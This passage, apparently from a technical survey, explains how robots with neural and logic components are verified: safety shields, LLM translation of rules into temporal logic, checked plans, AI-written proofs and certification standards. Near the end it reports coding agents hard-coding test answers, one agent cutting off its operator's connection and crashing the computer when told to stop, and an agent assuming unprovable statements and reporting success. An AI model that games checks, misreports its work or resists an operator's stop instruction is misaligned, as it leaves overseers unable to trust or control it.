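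In a video game, Fulton and colleagues tried to fix this by penalising the network whenever the guard blocked an action, but the penalties lowered performance and did not steer the network away from unsafe states. Penalties also led to a slower route in Alshiekh and colleagues' larger grid. The only version that found the best route there received no penalties and ranked three actions at a time, so the guard could use the network's second or third choice. That version learned to rely on the guard, so the guard must stay active after training.

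Engineers who train a network in simulation can also start with a strict guard to help it learn faster, then gradually disable the guard. After that, the robot has no guarantee unless they add a guard again before deployment.

### Weighting actions instead of blocking them

Yang and colleagues' own remedy is to make unsafe actions less likely instead of forbidding them. Their shield multiplies the probability of each action by the probability that it is safe, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

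new probability of a = (old probability of a) × P(safe if a) / P(safe)

Suppose the ward robot's policy chooses "enter" with probability 70% and "wait" with probability 30%, and the classifier gives an 80% chance that the room is occupied. Entering has a 20% chance of being safe and waiting is always safe, so P(safe) is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.44. The new probability of entering is 0.14 / 0.44, or about 32%. The chance of a forbidden entry falls from 56% to about 25%, a large improvement but far from a guarantee.

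The calculation is smooth, so the training method can take the shield into account. It also penalizes unsafe policies. In tests on two grid games and a car-racing game, with noisy sensors that were more than 99% accurate, the method had 51% fewer violations and 4.5% higher reward than training without a shield, and 24.5% fewer violations and 6.5% higher reward than a shield that rejects actions. In the racing game, the rejecting shield caused 18% more violations than no shield at all, even with perfect sensors, because it did not account for the car's momentum.

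Yang and colleagues could partly fix such short-sightedness by having the shield look further ahead, but the cost rose steeply. These are their results for a game with moving ghosts:

| Steps ahead | Sensors needed | Violations (normalised) | Time per evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.82 | 0.01 seconds |
| 2 | 12 | 0.65 | 0.08 seconds |
| 3 | 24 | 0.57 | 0.66 seconds |
| 4 | 40 | Not reported | 27.39 seconds |

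At 1.5 metres per second, the ward robot would travel about a metre during the three-step calculation and 41 metres during the four-step one.

Ascari and colleagues avoid this calculation by learning how safe a whole skill is. Their method multiplies the safety probabilities of the skill's steps and averages the products over the ways the skill can unfold. It learns this average from experience, without a model of the surroundings. On a street map where the robot sometimes repeated its previous move instead of making the one it chose, the skill-level shield led to 75% fewer violations than the one-step shield when the robot learned the safety estimates during training, and 98% fewer when it learned them beforehand. On a larger map, the robot learned to reach its goal with the skill-level shield but never did with the one-step shield. The tests assumed perfect sensors, and the method can't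 prove that a skill is safe because its safety estimates are learned.

### Guaranteeing a limit on risk

A hospital might accept a small risk if it has a guaranteed limit, but a limit on each step can still allow a large risk over a whole delivery. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* guarantees that each permitted action keeps the system in the safe set with probability at least 1 − ε. If ε is one in 1,000, the guaranteed probability of staying in that set for all 1,500 decisions of a five-minute delivery is only 0.999^1500, or about 22%.

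A risk limit on the whole trip creates a different difficulty, because a shield that guarantees the limit will interfere with some policies that already meet it. Suppose the ward robot takes whichever of two lifts arrives first, and each is equally likely. Each lift opens onto a shortcut with a 2% risk of breaking the rule, and the hospital accepts a 1% risk per trip. A policy that takes the shortcut from only one of the lifts has a 1% risk, which meets the limit, but a policy that takes the shortcut from whichever lift arrives has a 2% risk. When the robot leaves one lift and chooses the shortcut, the shield has no information about what the robot would have done at the other. To guarantee the limit, the shield must block at least one shortcut, even for a policy that takes only that one.

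Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, use an argument of this kind to prove that no shield can both guarantee a limit on risk and leave every acceptable policy unchanged. Their shields start by permitting only the safest actions, then add choices from a record of the robot's past behaviour. A shield adds a choice only if the worst policy it would then permit still meets the limit. The table compares these shields with a classical one, which blocks any action that adds risk. In both tasks, the robot's policy ignored safety.

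| Task | Risk limit | Risk without a shield | Actions allowed by the classical shield | Risk with the new shield | Actions allowed by the new shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery corridor | 10% | 12.5% | 2.0% | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| Slippery corridor | 20% | 12.5% | 2.0% | 12.5% | 96.8% |
| Drone delivery | 5% | 24.0% | 20.7% | 5.0% | 25.9% |
| Drone delivery | 20% | 24.0% | 20.7% | 20.0% | 65.6% |

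In the second row, the policy already met the limit, but the classical shield blocked 98% of its actions. In the last row, an older kind of probabilistic shield, which limits the extra risk of each action, permitted every action and left the risk at 24%.

Heck and colleagues can also extend the shield while the robot works. The shield blocks a new choice the first time and may permit it from the next trip onwards. They proved that updating the shield mid-trip could break the guarantee. The resulting shield depends on the order in which they add choices, and a permissive one may need a very long record.

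These guarantees require the probabilities in the model to be correct. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) likewise guarantees a risk limit during training and use, as long as engineers know how the safety-relevant part of the surroundings behaves. The settings are also much simpler than a hospital. The drone listed in the table moves on a grid of 104 squares, and *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) leaves fast-changing, continuous surroundings to future work.

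## What changes when a language model makes the plans?

In most of the robots described so far, engineers wrote the logic layer's rules and plans by hand, or an algorithm computed them from a formula. Language models now do some of this work, writing plans and robot code, translating rules from English into temporal logic, and judging whether a plan complies with a rule. These models are far too large to verify, but engineers can check much of their output.

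| What the language model does | What exact methods can check | What they can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Writes a plan or program | Whether this plan meets a formal rule in a model of the surroundings | Whether the next plan will, and whether the rule and the model are right |
| Translates a rule | Whether the formula is well formed, free of contradictions and not trivially true | Whether it means what the speaker meant |
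| Judges a plan | Its verdicts on rules that somebody has also written as formulas | Its verdicts on all other rules |

### One instruction from start to finish

Suppose a nurse tells the ward robot, "Take the antibiotics from the pharmacy to the isolation room, but never enter while it's occupied." A language model translates the second half into the rule used earlier:

G ((occupied and not inside) → X not inside)

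The language model then writes a candidate plan: collect the antibiotics, drive to the isolation room, wait one step if the room is occupied, enter, and unload. A converter turns the plan into an automaton, with a branch for every "if" and a loop for every "while". The model checker combines this automaton with a model of the ward in which people come and go.

The check fails with a counterexample in which the robot arrives while a patient is inside, waits one step and goes in, although the patient is still there. The software sends this sequence back to the language model, which changes "wait one step if the room is occupied" to "wait while the room is occupied". The revised plan passes, provided the robot reads the room correctly and enters in the same step.

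The proof covers everything people can do in the verification model, and it doesn't depend on how the language model arrived at the plan. But it covers only this plan, so the plan for the next instruction needs a new check. The language model may also keep returning faulty plans, so engineers have to limit the number of attempts and give the robot something safe to do if they all fail.

*EvoPlan* (Nukapotula, Moosavi and colleagues, 2026) points out that language-model planners can't guarantee safe or executable plans, whereas classical planners can. A classical planner searches a formal description of the available actions and their effects, often written in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). If a language model writes that description, though, the guarantee depends on whether the model translated the task correctly. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues,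 2026), a review of 38 studies, cites a benchmark on which language models correctly translated only 24.8% to 34.2% of the descriptions into PDDL.

Their review also gives a reason to check whole plans instead of single actions. In a study of software agents that carry out transactions, a filter blocked 94% of unsafe actions. But in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe ways to proceed. This is one study, and its agents weren't robots. Checking the whole plan would catch these unsafe alternatives in advance, though it wouldn't help the planner find a safe one.

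### A wrong rule that passes every check

Now suppose the language model drops the nurse's condition and translates "never enter while it's occupied" as "never enter":

G (not inside)

The formula is well formed and uses only symbols defined for the robot. A robot that stays in the corridor satisfies it and one that enters the room violates it, so it is neither contradictory nor trivially true. The language model then writes a plan that leaves the antibiotics in the corridor outside the room. The model checker correctly confirms that this plan never takes the robot inside. A run-time guard computed from the same formula finds nothing to block, so the plan passes every check even though the patient doesn't get the antibiotics.

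A formal delivery requirement would expose the mistake, because no plan could satisfy both formulas. But somebody has to include that requirement, and the language model has to translate it correctly too.

The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If the hospital's rule is "the robot may enter except when the room is occupied", a language model may translate this as "whenever the room is empty, the robot may enter". That formula doesn't restrict the robot when the room is occupied, so a plan that sends it in while a patient is there still passes. Dantas and colleagues call this problem false assurance.

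*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) reports this mistake in practice. One of the paper's requirements allows a manual override except under two conditions. Six language models each translated it five times, and only 5 of the 30 formulas were correct. The models often wrote that the override is permitted when neither condition holds, without forbidding it when either does.

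### How often translation fails

Newcomb and Ochoa tested language models on 15 requirements from real software documents. GPT 5.2, the best model, was right on the first attempt 83% of the time, and GPT 5-mini, the weakest, 63%. Long requirements weren't always the hardest. The models did well when each phrase corresponded to a logical operator and badly when a short sentence gave different people different permissions. Newcomb and Ochoa expect the model rankings to go out of date quickly but these patterns to last.

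Earlier results were worse. According to *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), GPT-4o correctly translated 49 of 112 requirements from two aerospace systems when given no examples.

Accuracy also falls as formulas become more complex. In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026), Bayat, Ozay and colleagues generated 1,475 formulas, some with up to 80 symbols and operators, and described each in four different English sentences. With a few examples to follow, Claude Opus 4.7 translated 69.0% of the sentences correctly and GPT-5.5 66.8%. Three quarters of the sentences were paraphrases written by language models, and the team had to rewrite 29.3% of these by hand. They reviewed only paraphrases that every tested model had mistranslated, so some of the remaining sentences may also be faulty.

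Automatic sanity checks catch only some mistakes. If a language model leaves out the outer brackets in the ward robot's rule, the formula means, by the usual conventions, "if the room is always occupied and the robot is always outside, the robot will be outside at the next moment". Every possible behaviour satisfies this, so a tool can detect that the formula is useless. But if the model wrote "never enter" instead of the intended rule, the tool couldn't detect the mistake.

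In *NeuroNL2LTL*, Quansah and Bonnah (2026) rewarded a fairly small language model during training for producing formulas that pass such checks. In tests, 86% of its formulas passed, but only 28% had the same meaning as the reference formula. More than half therefore passed the checks despite differing in meaning from the reference.

### The strongest results of 2026

*NeuroSTAR* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) compares the behaviours that different translations permit. Two language models each produce two candidate formulas, and the tool converts all four into automata. It then looks for behaviours that one candidate accepts and the others reject, or the reverse. If one candidate for the ward robot were "never enter" and another "never enter while occupied", the tool would find a behaviour in which the robot enters an empty room. A language model then decides whether the original sentence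 allows that behaviour, which is much easier than writing a formula, and the models that wrote the candidates get the answer as feedback.

The table compares NeuroSTAR's score with the average score of the same language models when each translates alone, given the same number of examples. All formulas are in LTLf, the version of LTL for behaviours that end.

| Test sentences | Language models alone | NeuroSTAR |
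|---|---|---|
| Robot instructions | 86.2% | 87.8% |
| Robot instructions, ambiguous ones removed or reworded | 93.4% | 96.4% |
| Sentences built from eight patterns | 76.5% | 75.8% |
| Sentences built from eight patterns, ambiguous ones removed | 97.4% | 100% |

Removing ambiguous sentences raised the scores more than the new method did. One example is "First go to the pharmacy, then go to the nurses' station and stay there," which leaves unclear whether the robot may pass the nurses' station on its way to the pharmacy. The original answer keys consistently allowed this, but Saha and colleagues argue that "first" suggests it is forbidden. They removed 60 sentences, 31% of the two sets, because the two readings led to different formulas. No translator can reliably choose the intended reading from such a sentence alone, so a better language model would still need clarification.

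In another standard set, 76% of the test items also appear word for word in the training data, which makes older scores on that set hard to trust.

Real rules are much longer than the robot instructions, which average 9 words. The sections of Virginia's driving code that the team tried next average 273 words. The four candidates agreed in meaning on 87% of the instructions but only 25% of the laws. No reference formulas exist for these laws, so the team had the tool produce a shortest possible violation of each formula and asked people whether it broke the actual law. They said it did for 89 of the 106 laws.

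A wrong formula can pass this test. The shortest violation of "never enter" is a single entry, and if the tool picks an entry into an occupied room, reviewers will agree that it breaks the hospital's rule. The tool also can't detect a mistake that all four candidates share, because it relies on disagreement between them. Saha and colleagues accepted this limitation because the candidates were much more likely to all be right than to all be wrong.

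Bayat and colleagues have the user check the formula instead. Their software translates it back into English using fixed grammar rules, and the user must confirm the translation before an algorithm synthesises a controller. For the mistranslated rule, the nurse would read something like "always, the robot is not in the isolation room" and could notice the missing condition. This works for short rules, but few people would spot an error in the English version of a formula with 80 parts.

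### RepV: predicting the model checker's verdict

A hospital could ask a language model whether a plan complies with an English rule instead of translating the rule into formal logic, but the model's answer may be wrong. In *RepV*, Yang, Bhatt and colleagues (2025) train a small network to predict when the answer is wrong.

In their system, one language model writes a plan as a short Python program. A second one, the interpreter, reads the plan and the English rule, then gives a verdict and a reason. For training, the team wrote 15 rules both in English and as formulas, and used the model checker NuSMV to determine the correct verdicts for 400 plans. The small network converts the text of each plan and reason into ten numbers, which are the coordinates of a point. Training moves the points so that a flat boundary separates the cases where the interpreter's verdict matched NuSMV's from those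 where it didn't.

RepV needs no formula for a new rule. It keeps the interpreter's verdict if the point lands on the "agreed" side and reverses the verdict otherwise. In one test, the interpreter rejected a plan for crossing an intersection. RepV estimated a 97.1% chance that this verdict was wrong and accepted the plan, and the model checker later confirmed that the plan complied.

The paper uses "safe" for any case where the interpreter and the model checker agree, even if they agree that the plan breaks the rule. The space therefore doesn't directly separate compliant plans from non-compliant ones, so RepV determines compliance by combining the point's position with the interpreter's verdict.

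RepV's final verdicts were at least 95% accurate for a simulated car and a wheeled robot that took the same commands, and at least 90% accurate for a legged robot and a drone that were not in the training data. If the ward robot made 20 plans a day, at 95% accuracy about one good plan would be rejected or bad plan accepted each day.

The team also retrained the planner on plans with high estimated probabilities. The retrained planners had compliance rates 10% to 20% higher than planners trained with other methods.

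RepV's probabilistic guarantee is an estimate of how likely its verdict is to match the model checker's. The team calculates it from the point's distance to the centre of the nearest cluster, using 400 further plans with known verdicts. The guarantee applies only to plans and rules like those 400, which came from the driving simulator. It therefore doesn't extend to the legged robot or the drone, although accuracy stayed high on both. It also doesn't cover errors in the formulas, the model of the surroundings or the robot's sensors.

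RepV saves the work of writing a formula for every new rule, but it doesn't save computation on plans like these. NuSMV checked each one in under a tenth of a second, while RepV took about 2.5 seconds. RepV therefore makes most sense where rules change often and an occasional wrong verdict is acceptable.

### NESYRO: checking code, then trying things out

A program can be logically correct and still fail because the robot lacks information. For example, a robot that has to put a tomato in a drawer may not know whether the drawer is locked. *Towards Reliable Code-as-Policies* (Ahn, Choi and colleagues, 2025) presents NESYRO, which alternates between checking code and gathering missing information.

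In NESYRO, a language model writes a task specification and a program. The solver Z3 checks whether the program satisfies the specification and reports any violations, and the language model revises the program until it passes. A classical planner then scores each skill in the program in turn, giving it 1 if it is possible given what the robot knows and 0 if it isn't. NESYRO multiplies this score by a language model's estimate of how plausible the skill is. If the product is too low, the language model writes a short trial program, for example to test whether a drawer opens. The trial program goes through the same checks before the robot runs it, and the language model uses what the robot learns to rewrite the doubtful step.

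On a real robot arm with some information missing, NESYRO completed 57.5% of tasks. Code as Policies, an earlier method in which a language model writes the program without these checks, completed 10.6%. Irreversible mistakes fell from 53 to 7. When the robot had all the relevant information from the start, NESYRO completed 68.8%, so most of the remaining failures had other causes. For example, the arm often failed to press a light switch accurately.

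Both kinds of check mattered. In simulation, success fell from 61.9% to 44.3% without the planner's score, and to 37.1% without the language model's.

Z3's check is exact, but the language model writes both the program and the specification. If it translates the instruction incorrectly, both can contain the same mistake, and the program will then pass the check. The planner also relies on people to describe each skill's conditions and effects in advance.

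### Networks without a logic layer

Some developers remove the logic layer. A vision-language-action network (VLA), such as OpenVLA, turns camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. It has no explicit plan or stored belief for a model checker to examine. Engineers can still test it, guard its movements or use it as a skill inside a larger plan. But to check that the ward robot confirms a patient's name before handing over a medicine, they would need a separate monitor that recognises both steps from outside the network.

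The opposite approach is to have a language model write the whole policy as program code. *RHO* (Elmaaroufi, Svegliato and colleagues, 2026) lets a coding agent practise in a simulator. The agent edits a program of several files, runs it, reads the error messages and tries again. The search keeps every version that is the best so far on at least one task, because a version that is poor overall may still lead to the best final program. After training, the program stays fixed. In the main tests, it ran without a language model, though it still called neural networks to recognise and grasp objects.

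They tested the result on LIBERO-PRO, which takes familiar simulated tasks and swaps the objects' positions or changes the instructions:

| Policy | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| RHO | 45.0% |
| CaP-Agent0, which writes and corrects code while the robot works | 18.2% |
| π0.5, a VLA | 12.8% |
| OpenVLA, a VLA | 0.0% |

The comparison between RHO and the VLAs is uneven because RHO's agent had ready-made functions for perception, grasping and movement, while the VLAs had learned from demonstrations of the original tasks. The comparison with CaP-Agent0 is fairer because it had the same functions as RHO. All the tests took place in simulation.

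Explicit structure can also reduce the energy needed for training. AlgeriaTech News reports that a neuro-symbolic system from Tufts University outperformed a vision-language-action model (VLA) on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 1% of the training energy. The puzzle suits a logic layer particularly well because it has a few exact rules.

### Is generated code easier to verify?

People can read a program and find the line that caused a failure, which they can't do with a VLA's parameters. *Code Evolution for Control* (2026) goes further, describing policies written in code as open to formal verification, and Hu et al. (2026), in *Multimodal LLM-Assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies*, call their method promising for verifiable control. Their evolved programs performed about as well as a standard learning method on two control tasks, but that result doesn't show that the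 programs are easy to verify.

The best evidence for the claim comes from short programs. RepV's plans consist of a few commands joined by "if" and "while", with sensor readings that are either true or false, which is why NuSMV could check them so quickly. The check treats each command as a single abstract action, so it covers the order of the robot's decisions but not how the robot carries them out.

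RHO's programs are much harder to check. The best one estimates shapes from camera data, compares detections from two neural networks, calculates whether the arm can reach an object, and retries with a new plan when something goes wrong. Proving that it always works would require proofs about the networks and the physics as well as the code. Even for the code alone, verification is undecidable in a general-purpose language such as Python. Elmaaroufi and colleagues evaluated their programs by running them and don't report a formal proof.

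The team measured the effect of requiring programs in a form that is easier to check. With the language model Qwen3.6-27B, programs in any form completed 35.0% of tasks, while programs written as finite-state machines completed 18.1%. The restriction may not explain the whole drop, because the agent writing state machines ran its programs in the simulator 5 times during training, compared with 61 times for the unrestricted agent. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, programs that had to be behaviour trees, which *BehaVerify* can check, completed 33.9% of tasks, but the team gives no result for the same search without that restriction.

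Generated code also needs checking because the search rewards high scores, however the agent gets them. In early runs, RHO's coding agents cheated, for example by writing the answers to particular test cases into their code. When the team told one agent to stop, it cut off the operator's connection and crashed the computer. The team then isolated the agents from the scoring software. This protects the scores, but a program can still score well in simulation while breaking a rule that the score doesn't measure.

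## How much work does a guarantee take, and how long does it last?

Before a tool can check a robot, people have to write its requirements in a formal language and build a model of its surroundings. For many proofs they also have to guide the tool, and that labor has often cost far more than the computing time. They have to repeat some of this work whenever the robot or its surroundings change.

### What documented projects took

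The best records of proof effort come from ordinary software. seL4 is a kernel, the core of an operating system, and its developers proved that its code matches its specification. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025) reports about 12 person-years of work for 8,500 lines of code, at $350 a line, or about $3 million in total. Ebner (2026), in *SafeJIT*, gives 20 person-years, including general frameworks and tools. Small programs can also take a lot of work. *Rely-guarantee Reasoning about Concurrent Memory Management* (2023) reports about 26 person-months for a memory manager with around 400 lines of code. The team spent 14 of those person-months on the memory manager and the rest on a reusable framework.

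*QED at Large* (2020), a survey, cites studies of seL4 which found that effort rises in proportion to the length of a proof, which in turn rises with the square of the size of the property. If engineers could split a specification into four equal, independent parts, they would need only 4 × (1/4)² = 1/4 of the work. But real parts are seldom independent. Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, quotes members of the seL4 project who found that the interfaces between parts of a proof were rarely small or stable.

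Records of robot verification list the number of requirements and proof steps instead of hours. *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2025) describes four projects that used FRET, a NASA tool that turns structured English into temporal logic. For an aircraft engine controller, the team turned an industrial partner's 14 plain-English requirements into 42 formal ones after talking to experts and studying the test cases. For a rover that inspects hot spots, the team derived 28 requirements from an analysis of what could go wrong. They had to add variables to seven of these because FRET's logic can't express "every" or "some".

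In *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots* (2019), Bohrer, Tan and colleagues used differential dynamic logic to prove that a robot obeys the speed limit at each waypoint on its route. The proof took 279 human interventions, while software handled about 54,000 steps. Proving that the robot can also reach the next waypoint took another 589 interventions, even though the team reused part of the first proof. The proofs needed people mainly to find the invariants.

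No published project appears to have recorded the person-months spent verifying a robot with both a logic layer and neural networks, or how much of that time went into building the model.

### Proofs written by AI

In 2026, AI agents began writing very large proofs with little human labour. Kaashoek and Zeldovich used them to verify xv6, a small kernel used for teaching (*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, 2026). Ebner used them to write and verify SafeJIT, a small program that runs JavaScript. The table compares these projects with the two that people did by hand.

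| Project | Who wrote the proof | What it establishes | Lines of code | Lines of specification and proof | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | People | The code matches its specification | 8,700 | About 200,000 | About 12 person-years, without general frameworks |
| Memory manager | People | Correctness, safety and security | About 400 | About 34,000 | About 26 person-months |
| xv6 | AI agents | The kernel stays safe, and some programs print only what they should | 6,657 | About 1.6 million | 102 calendar days |
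| SafeJIT | AI agents | The program never crashes | About 6,500 | About 485,000 | 29 calendar days |

Even if Ebner worked on it full time, SafeJIT took about one person-month, compared with more than 140 for seL4. But this ratio overstates the reduction in effort, because proving that a program never crashes establishes much less than proving that it meets its specification.

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) reports that a junior developer needed about six weeks to write an encryption program and prove that it has no run-time errors, such as numbers too large for their storage. With an AI agent, a comparable program and proof took about six hours of supervision, about a fortieth of the time. Counting review and preparing the agent's instructions, Philipp estimates that the agent cuts the work by a factor of 20 to 40, but this estimate rests on a single comparison.

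People still made important decisions in these projects. Kaashoek and Zeldovich designed the overall approach and many of the intermediate specifications, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper. Ebner wrote only about 180 prompts, 68 of which were some version of "please continue". But on the fifth day he noticed that the agent was using an unsuitable method, and the agent had to convert about 28,000 lines of proof.

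None of these projects verified a robot. Similar agents could probably prove properties of the ward robot's planning program or its braking guard. They would help less with exhaustive checks because a language model can't shrink a system's state space, as Donaldson points out.

### What a proof checker can't catch

A proof checker rejects any faulty step, so nobody has to trust the AI agent or read hundreds of thousands of lines. But the checker can't determine whether the theorem is the right one to prove. According to Ebner, people still have to check the statement of the theorem, the axioms it relies on, and the model of the computer.

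Errors in that model hid two bugs in SafeJIT. A processor keeps copies of recent instructions, and a program that writes new code must request that the old copies be discarded. SafeJIT didn't account for that request failing. The agent's first model left out the stored copies, so the proof succeeded despite the bug. The model also limited memory addresses to a smaller range than some computers allow. Ebner asked an agent built on a different language model to review the assumptions, and it found both problems within minutes. Once the model was corrected, the proofs failed at the faulty code.

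Specifications can have gaps too. In Philipp's project, an agent swapped two fields when calculating an encryption key. The program passed every proof because nobody had specified the order of the fields, and the mistake was discovered only when the program tried to communicate with an independent one. Another agent, unable to prove some statements, told the tool to assume them and reported success. *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) found a similar tendency to weaken what had to be proved, and recommends that human experts take charge of the specification.

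Checking the formal statements can become people's main task. *Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026) reports a 1,938-line proof that cost $139 in language-model fees. The reviewers mainly checked whether its definitions and theorems matched the original paper. Some tools make such reviews easier. Harmonic's Aristotle, which checks software and chip designs, lists the assumptions behind each result, according to EconoTimes' *Harmonic Adds Formal Checks for C Software and Verilog Hardware* (2026).

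This problem is likely to be worse for robots. Kaashoek, Zeldovich and Ebner could start from an official model of the RISC-V processor, but nobody publishes an official model of a hospital's floors and patients. An AI agent could write a flawless proof about the ward robot's brakes that assumes the floor is dry, and the proof wouldn't apply when the floor is wet.

### What a change does to a proof

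A proof about a fixed model stays correct, but it stops applying to the robot when one of its assumptions becomes false. The table shows how four changes would affect the ward robot.

| Change | Assumption that may fail | Work to redo | Results that still hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers retrain the occupancy classifier | Its error rates | Test the classifier and recalculate the risk of a forbidden entry | The planner enters only after an "empty" reading |
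| The brakes wear | The braking rate | Put the new rate into the guard's formula, and recheck any network proved to stay inside the old envelope | The proof of the formula, which covers every braking rate |
| The robot moves to a new ward | The map, the lighting and how people behave | Check the planner on the new map, and test the classifier and skills there | The proof of the braking formula |
| The hospital changes a rule | The specification | Check the planner again and recompute any shield | The classifier's error rates and the skills' contracts |

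Wear is gradual, so the guarantee can lapse unnoticed unless the robot compares its motion with the model, as it does with Fulton and Platzer's alarm.

Contracts limit how much engineers must re-verify after retraining a skill. If the retrained skill still meets its old contract, the proof that combines the skills doesn't change. In the earlier example of eight skills, engineers would need 792 failure-free trials of the retrained skill instead of 6,336 for all eight. Retraining can also change where the robot stops, so the next skill may need another 792 trials, for a total of 1,584.

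Without such separation, even a modest change can take a lot of work to verify. Donaldson notes that when the seL4 team added one feature to the kernel, re-verifying it took about a person-year. AI may reduce this work in particular, because an agent can use the old proof as a pattern. *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (2026) cites a project in which an agent adapted an existing compiler proof into a new one of about 7,800 lines in about 96 hours.

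Bohrer and colleagues designed their proof for reuse. The robot's braking rate, reaction delay and tolerance are symbols in the proof, so engineers can enter new values without redoing it. A run-time guard checks the steering and speed commands, so engineers can also replace the controller. The proof still assumes perfect sensors and motion close to a simple model.

In the team's driving simulator tests with three versions of a standard controller, the car's motion broke the model's assumptions in 4% to 14% of checks on two slower courses and 66% on a fast one. When this happened, the guard braked. The full guarantee no longer applied, but the team saw no safety violations. A proof that is reusable in principle may therefore apply only about a third of the time at high speed.

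### Reusing the proof of a network

Retraining usually changes many of a network's weights, so engineers can't recheck only the part that changed, as they often can with ordinary code. They can still reuse how the verifier split the earlier proof into cases. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) presents IVAN, a tool that records the useful splits from one proof and starts from them when checking the updated network.

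The two-unit network from earlier shows how this saves time. The verifier first tried the whole problem and failed, then branched on the first unit and proved both cases, which took three calculations. Suppose retraining changes the output from y₁ − 2y₂ to y₁ − 1.9y₂. The verifier can start with the same two cases and prove in only two calculations that the output still never exceeds 1.5. It recalculates the limits for the new weights, so the new proof doesn't depend on the old one being correct.

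IVAN was up to 43 times faster than verifying from scratch, but on average (geometric mean) it was 2.4 times faster. It helps only with properties that a verifier can prove, so engineers would still have to measure the classifier's error rate again.

### Robots that update and recheck their own plans

If a robot works far from its engineers, it may have to do some of this repair itself. *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning* (Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues, 2020) proposed a design for belief-desire-intention programs in which the robot stores the conditions each action needs and the results it should produce.

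Suppose the ward robot's description lists a maximum of 60 seconds for driving to the nurses' station, but a worn wheel now makes the trip take 80. The robot detects the mismatch and, after repeated failures, marks the action as unreliable. A planner looks for another route. If there isn't a suitable one, the robot learns a new description with the longer time, the planner patches the affected plans, and the model checker AJPF checks the patched plans against the safety requirements.

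If a replacement action produces all the results of the old one, the robot might not have to recheck everything. Stringer and colleagues left the exact conditions for future work. They assumed that the reports the robot receives are correct. They advised stopping the robot wherever learning from failure would be dangerous.

The 2020 paper contained no implementation. A 2023 follow-up, *Updating action descriptions and plans for cognitive agents*, describes a working version that tracks actions, learns new descriptions and patches plans. Its stated contributions do not include automatic rechecking, so the step that would preserve the guarantee remains the least tested. Rechecking could also be slow, as AJPF was on the satellite program.

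Delgrange proposes that robots learn a model of their surroundings and verify it at the same time. If a corridor is blocked, a language model would revise the specification and write a new model of the building in a probabilistic model checker's input language. The checker would look for errors, and the robot would gather more experience and repeat the process. To avoid harmful updates, the robot could keep every model that fits its data and accept a new policy only if it performs at least as well as the old one in all of them.

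Researchers have tested parts of this plan separately. The method for accepting policies works with data collected in advance and sets of states small enough to list, but it doesn't yet scale to larger problems. Delgrange presents the complete system as a research agenda rather than something already built. Letting a language model revise the specification is also risky. If the rule about the isolation room made a delivery impossible, the model could drop the rule, and the new plan would then be easy to verify.

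### What certifiers ask for

The European Union's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) applies from 20 January 2027, so the older Machinery Directive still applies in December 2026. The new regulation has special rules for safety functions with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. Manufacturers must have an independent body assess these functions rather than approve them themselves. They must also set limits on the safety functions in advance, and the machine may not change its own rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while it is learning. The machine must stay within its defined task and area of movement, and the manufacturer must ensure that data about its safety decisions is kept for a year.

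The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so it's unclear whether the term covers a network that stops learning before the robot is sold. Designers can avoid the question by giving the safety function to a guard that doesn't use machine learning. Retraining after the sale can also shift legal responsibility. If a hospital retrains the ward robot in a way the manufacturer didn't plan, and this creates a risk that requires new protective measures, the hospital may take on the manufacturer's duties.

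The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, has one part for the robot and another for the complete installation. The standard requires manufacturers to assess the hazards and show that safety functions, such as an emergency stop, are reliable enough, but it doesn't require a formal proof. It also doesn't cover service robots, so the ward robot would need a different standard, such as ISO 13482 for personal care robots.

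ASTM F3269, an aviation standard for run-time guards, describes how an aircraft can use a complex function that engineers can't fully verify within a Simplex-style arrangement. Most of the evidence then concerns the monitor, the switch and the backup controller.

Formal proofs already count as evidence for some aviation software. DO-333, a supplement to the software standard DO-178C, lets developers replace some reviews and tests with formal analysis if they can justify that the method is sound. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, recommends formal proof for its two middle safety levels and highly recommends it for the highest. In *Formal Reasoning for Compositional Systems Engineering (FORCE)* (CAV 2026), Darren Cofer of Collins Aerospace writes that large technology companies use formal methods at scale, but that barriers to adoption remain in defence and aerospace.

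In certification, a proof is usually part of an assurance case, a structured argument that divides a safety claim into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. For the ward robot, model checking could support the claim about the planner, and test results could support the claim about the classifier. Yan, Foster and colleagues automated much of this process in *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots* (2026) and applied it to several robots, including one that delivers mail. When the design changes, their software can rerun the checks and update the case. If the requirements change, someone must first rewrite them in structured English.

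Certifiers also need to know that the robot's code matches the model in the proof. The 2018 survey *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* found this link unclear even in the few projects that generated code from a specification. The xv6 and SafeJIT proofs avoid this problem by covering the compiled program itself, and Bohrer and colleagues' tools extend their proof to the guard's machine code. Philipp's proofs stop at the source code, so they also depend on the compiler translating it correctly.
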